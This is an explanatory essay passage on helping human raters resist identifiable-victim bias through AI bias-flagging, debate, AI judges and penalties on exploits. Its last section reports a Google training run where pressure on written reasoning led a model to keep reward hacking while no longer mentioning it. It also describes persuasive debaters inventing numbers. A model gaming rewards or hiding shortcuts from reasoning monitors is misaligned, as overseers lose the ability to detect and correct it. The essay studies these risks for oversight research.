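An AI assistant could mark the passages that might mislead the rater and leave the decision to her. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) tested whether models can find such passages in news articles. Two trained annotators marked 50 English articles for nine kinds of bias trigger, including the identifiable victim effect, and a third person decided the final labels. The study then tested how well six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, could reproduce those labels.

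The scores are F1 values, which count both missed triggers and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false alarms + missed)

With ten annotated articles as examples, the models had an F1 of 0.64 to 0.69 at naming which triggers an article contained, close to the 0.75 the two annotators scored against each other. At finding the passages, the best model scored only 0.22, compared with 0.50 for the annotators. A model that marks 20 passages in an article with 20 triggers, and gets four right, has an F1 of 0.2.

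Identifiable victims were among the hardest triggers to find. The models scored an average of 0.09 at locating them, although the annotators agreed on them fairly well. Only seven articles contained this trigger, so the figure is imprecise. The models also worked from one-line definitions, while the annotators had a full guide and practice rounds, so better instructions might help.

False alarms could do more harm than missed passages. The models often flagged words that commonly accompany a bias, whether or not the passage was misleading. In one article with no triggers, all six models marked a plain report of a death toll as negativity bias and a fact attributed to a public health agency as authority bias. An assistant that made the same mistakes on the $10,000 question might warn the rater about the malaria figures and their source, the information she most needs.

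For the same reason, an assistant that lists what an answer leaves out may help raters more than one that marks suspicious passages. The rater can check whether the answer omits the nets' expected benefit without deciding whether the child's story is manipulative.

### An opponent for the story

In debate, two AI models argue for different answers and a rater decides which has the better case. Debate is meant to help raters recognize flaws they would have missed if an opponent hadn't pointed them out. For the $10,000 question, the model arguing against the story answer could say that the same money would be expected to save two children if spent on malaria nets.

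This would restore the missing information but wouldn't necessarily remove the story's appeal. Suppose a rater hasn't noticed the omission and thinks the two answers are equally good. With its bonus of 0.8, the story answer then wins 69% of comparisons. Once the opponent supplies the number, the rater sees that the story answer is worse by 0.5, but if the bonus stays the same, that answer still wins 57%.

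The number might also reduce the bonus, as statistics reduced gifts to Rokia, but the failed replications make that result weak evidence of how a rater would react.

The opponent could instead describe a child dying of malaria. If this story were as moving as the first, it would add 0.8 to the other side and the two bonuses would cancel. The story answer's share would then fall to 38%, the same as with no bias. But two stories are rarely equally moving. For example, the mock jurors who read both statements ended up closer to those who had read only the defendant's.

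So a debater needs to reply differently to an omitted number than to a moving story. Supplying the number corrects what the rater believes about the answers, while telling a second story at best offsets the effect of the first. Training debaters to win would favor whichever reply persuades the judge. If stories work better, both sides will learn to tell them, and the outcome will depend on who has the more moving one. That would probably be the side arguing for the surgery, because the child awaiting it has a name and a photograph, while nobody knows which children the nets would save.

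An opponent might also invent a number, since training or instructing a model to persuade can make its claims less accurate. A safer arrangement would let the opponent add only facts whose sources the rater can open, and would reward it for finding real omissions whether or not the rater changes her mind.

### Judges with written principles

Developers can also replace the rater with an AI judge that compares answers using written principles. A principle for the $10,000 question might be to prefer the answer that states how many people each option is expected to help. Anthropic's constitution for Claude contains broader rules of this kind, including the one against exploiting people's biases.

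Written principles have advantages over raters' instincts because outsiders can read and criticize them, and a judge can apply them to millions of answers without getting tired. But the judge still has to interpret them. A judge that already favors the named child may rate the story answer as satisfying a principle about "caring for everyone affected".

The wording of the principle probably matters a lot. In Raiyan's donation experiments, a warning about the bias did not remove it, but an instruction to think about lives saved per dollar did. But that instruction worked by settling the moral question in advance, and people who believe those in immediate danger should come first would object. The principle about stating the numbers is more neutral, because an answer can follow it and still recommend the operation.

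A judge given detailed criteria may still reward something else. The Gemma model that judged its own arguments had to consider 15 aspects of argument quality before choosing. On pairs of arguments written by people, it agreed with human ratings in 78.5% of the cases where its choice didn't depend on the order of the arguments. But in its own arguments, it most strongly rewarded words such as "must" and "should", which became much more common during training. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that a judge's accuracy on human writing doesn't show what it will reward in a model's writing.

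That warning also applies to tests for shared bias. A judge may agree with raters because an answer is good or because both are biased toward the same story. To tell these apart, a developer could test the judge on pairs of answers that differ only in whether they name the victim, then repeat the test on the trained model's own answers, where any new habits would appear.

### Penalizing the visible signs

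Penalizing an exploit, the natural next step after finding it, can go wrong, as a training run at Google shows. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), training in this run put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google tracked the model's reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task properly.

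The model used words associated with shortcuts 61% less often, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

In a similar run that hid the reasoning from training, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's view that training pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run. That run was small and not part of any released model, and the figures are about shortcuts, not moral advice.

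The loss matters because written reasoning is one of the better ways to catch an exploit. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that a monitor was much better at detecting reward hacking in coding tasks when it read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs. Suppose a model writes in its reasoning, "The grader will like a story about one child", and then leaves the figures out of its answer. Penalizing that sentence could teach the model to stop writing it while still giving the same answer.

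Penalties on the answer itself carry a similar risk when they target a surface feature such as a name, because the model can drop the name and keep the story. A penalty for omitting the nets' expected benefit is harder to evade, because the easiest way to avoid it is to give the user the number. The model could still make up the number or bury it in the last line, so someone would have to check that it is correct and easy to find.
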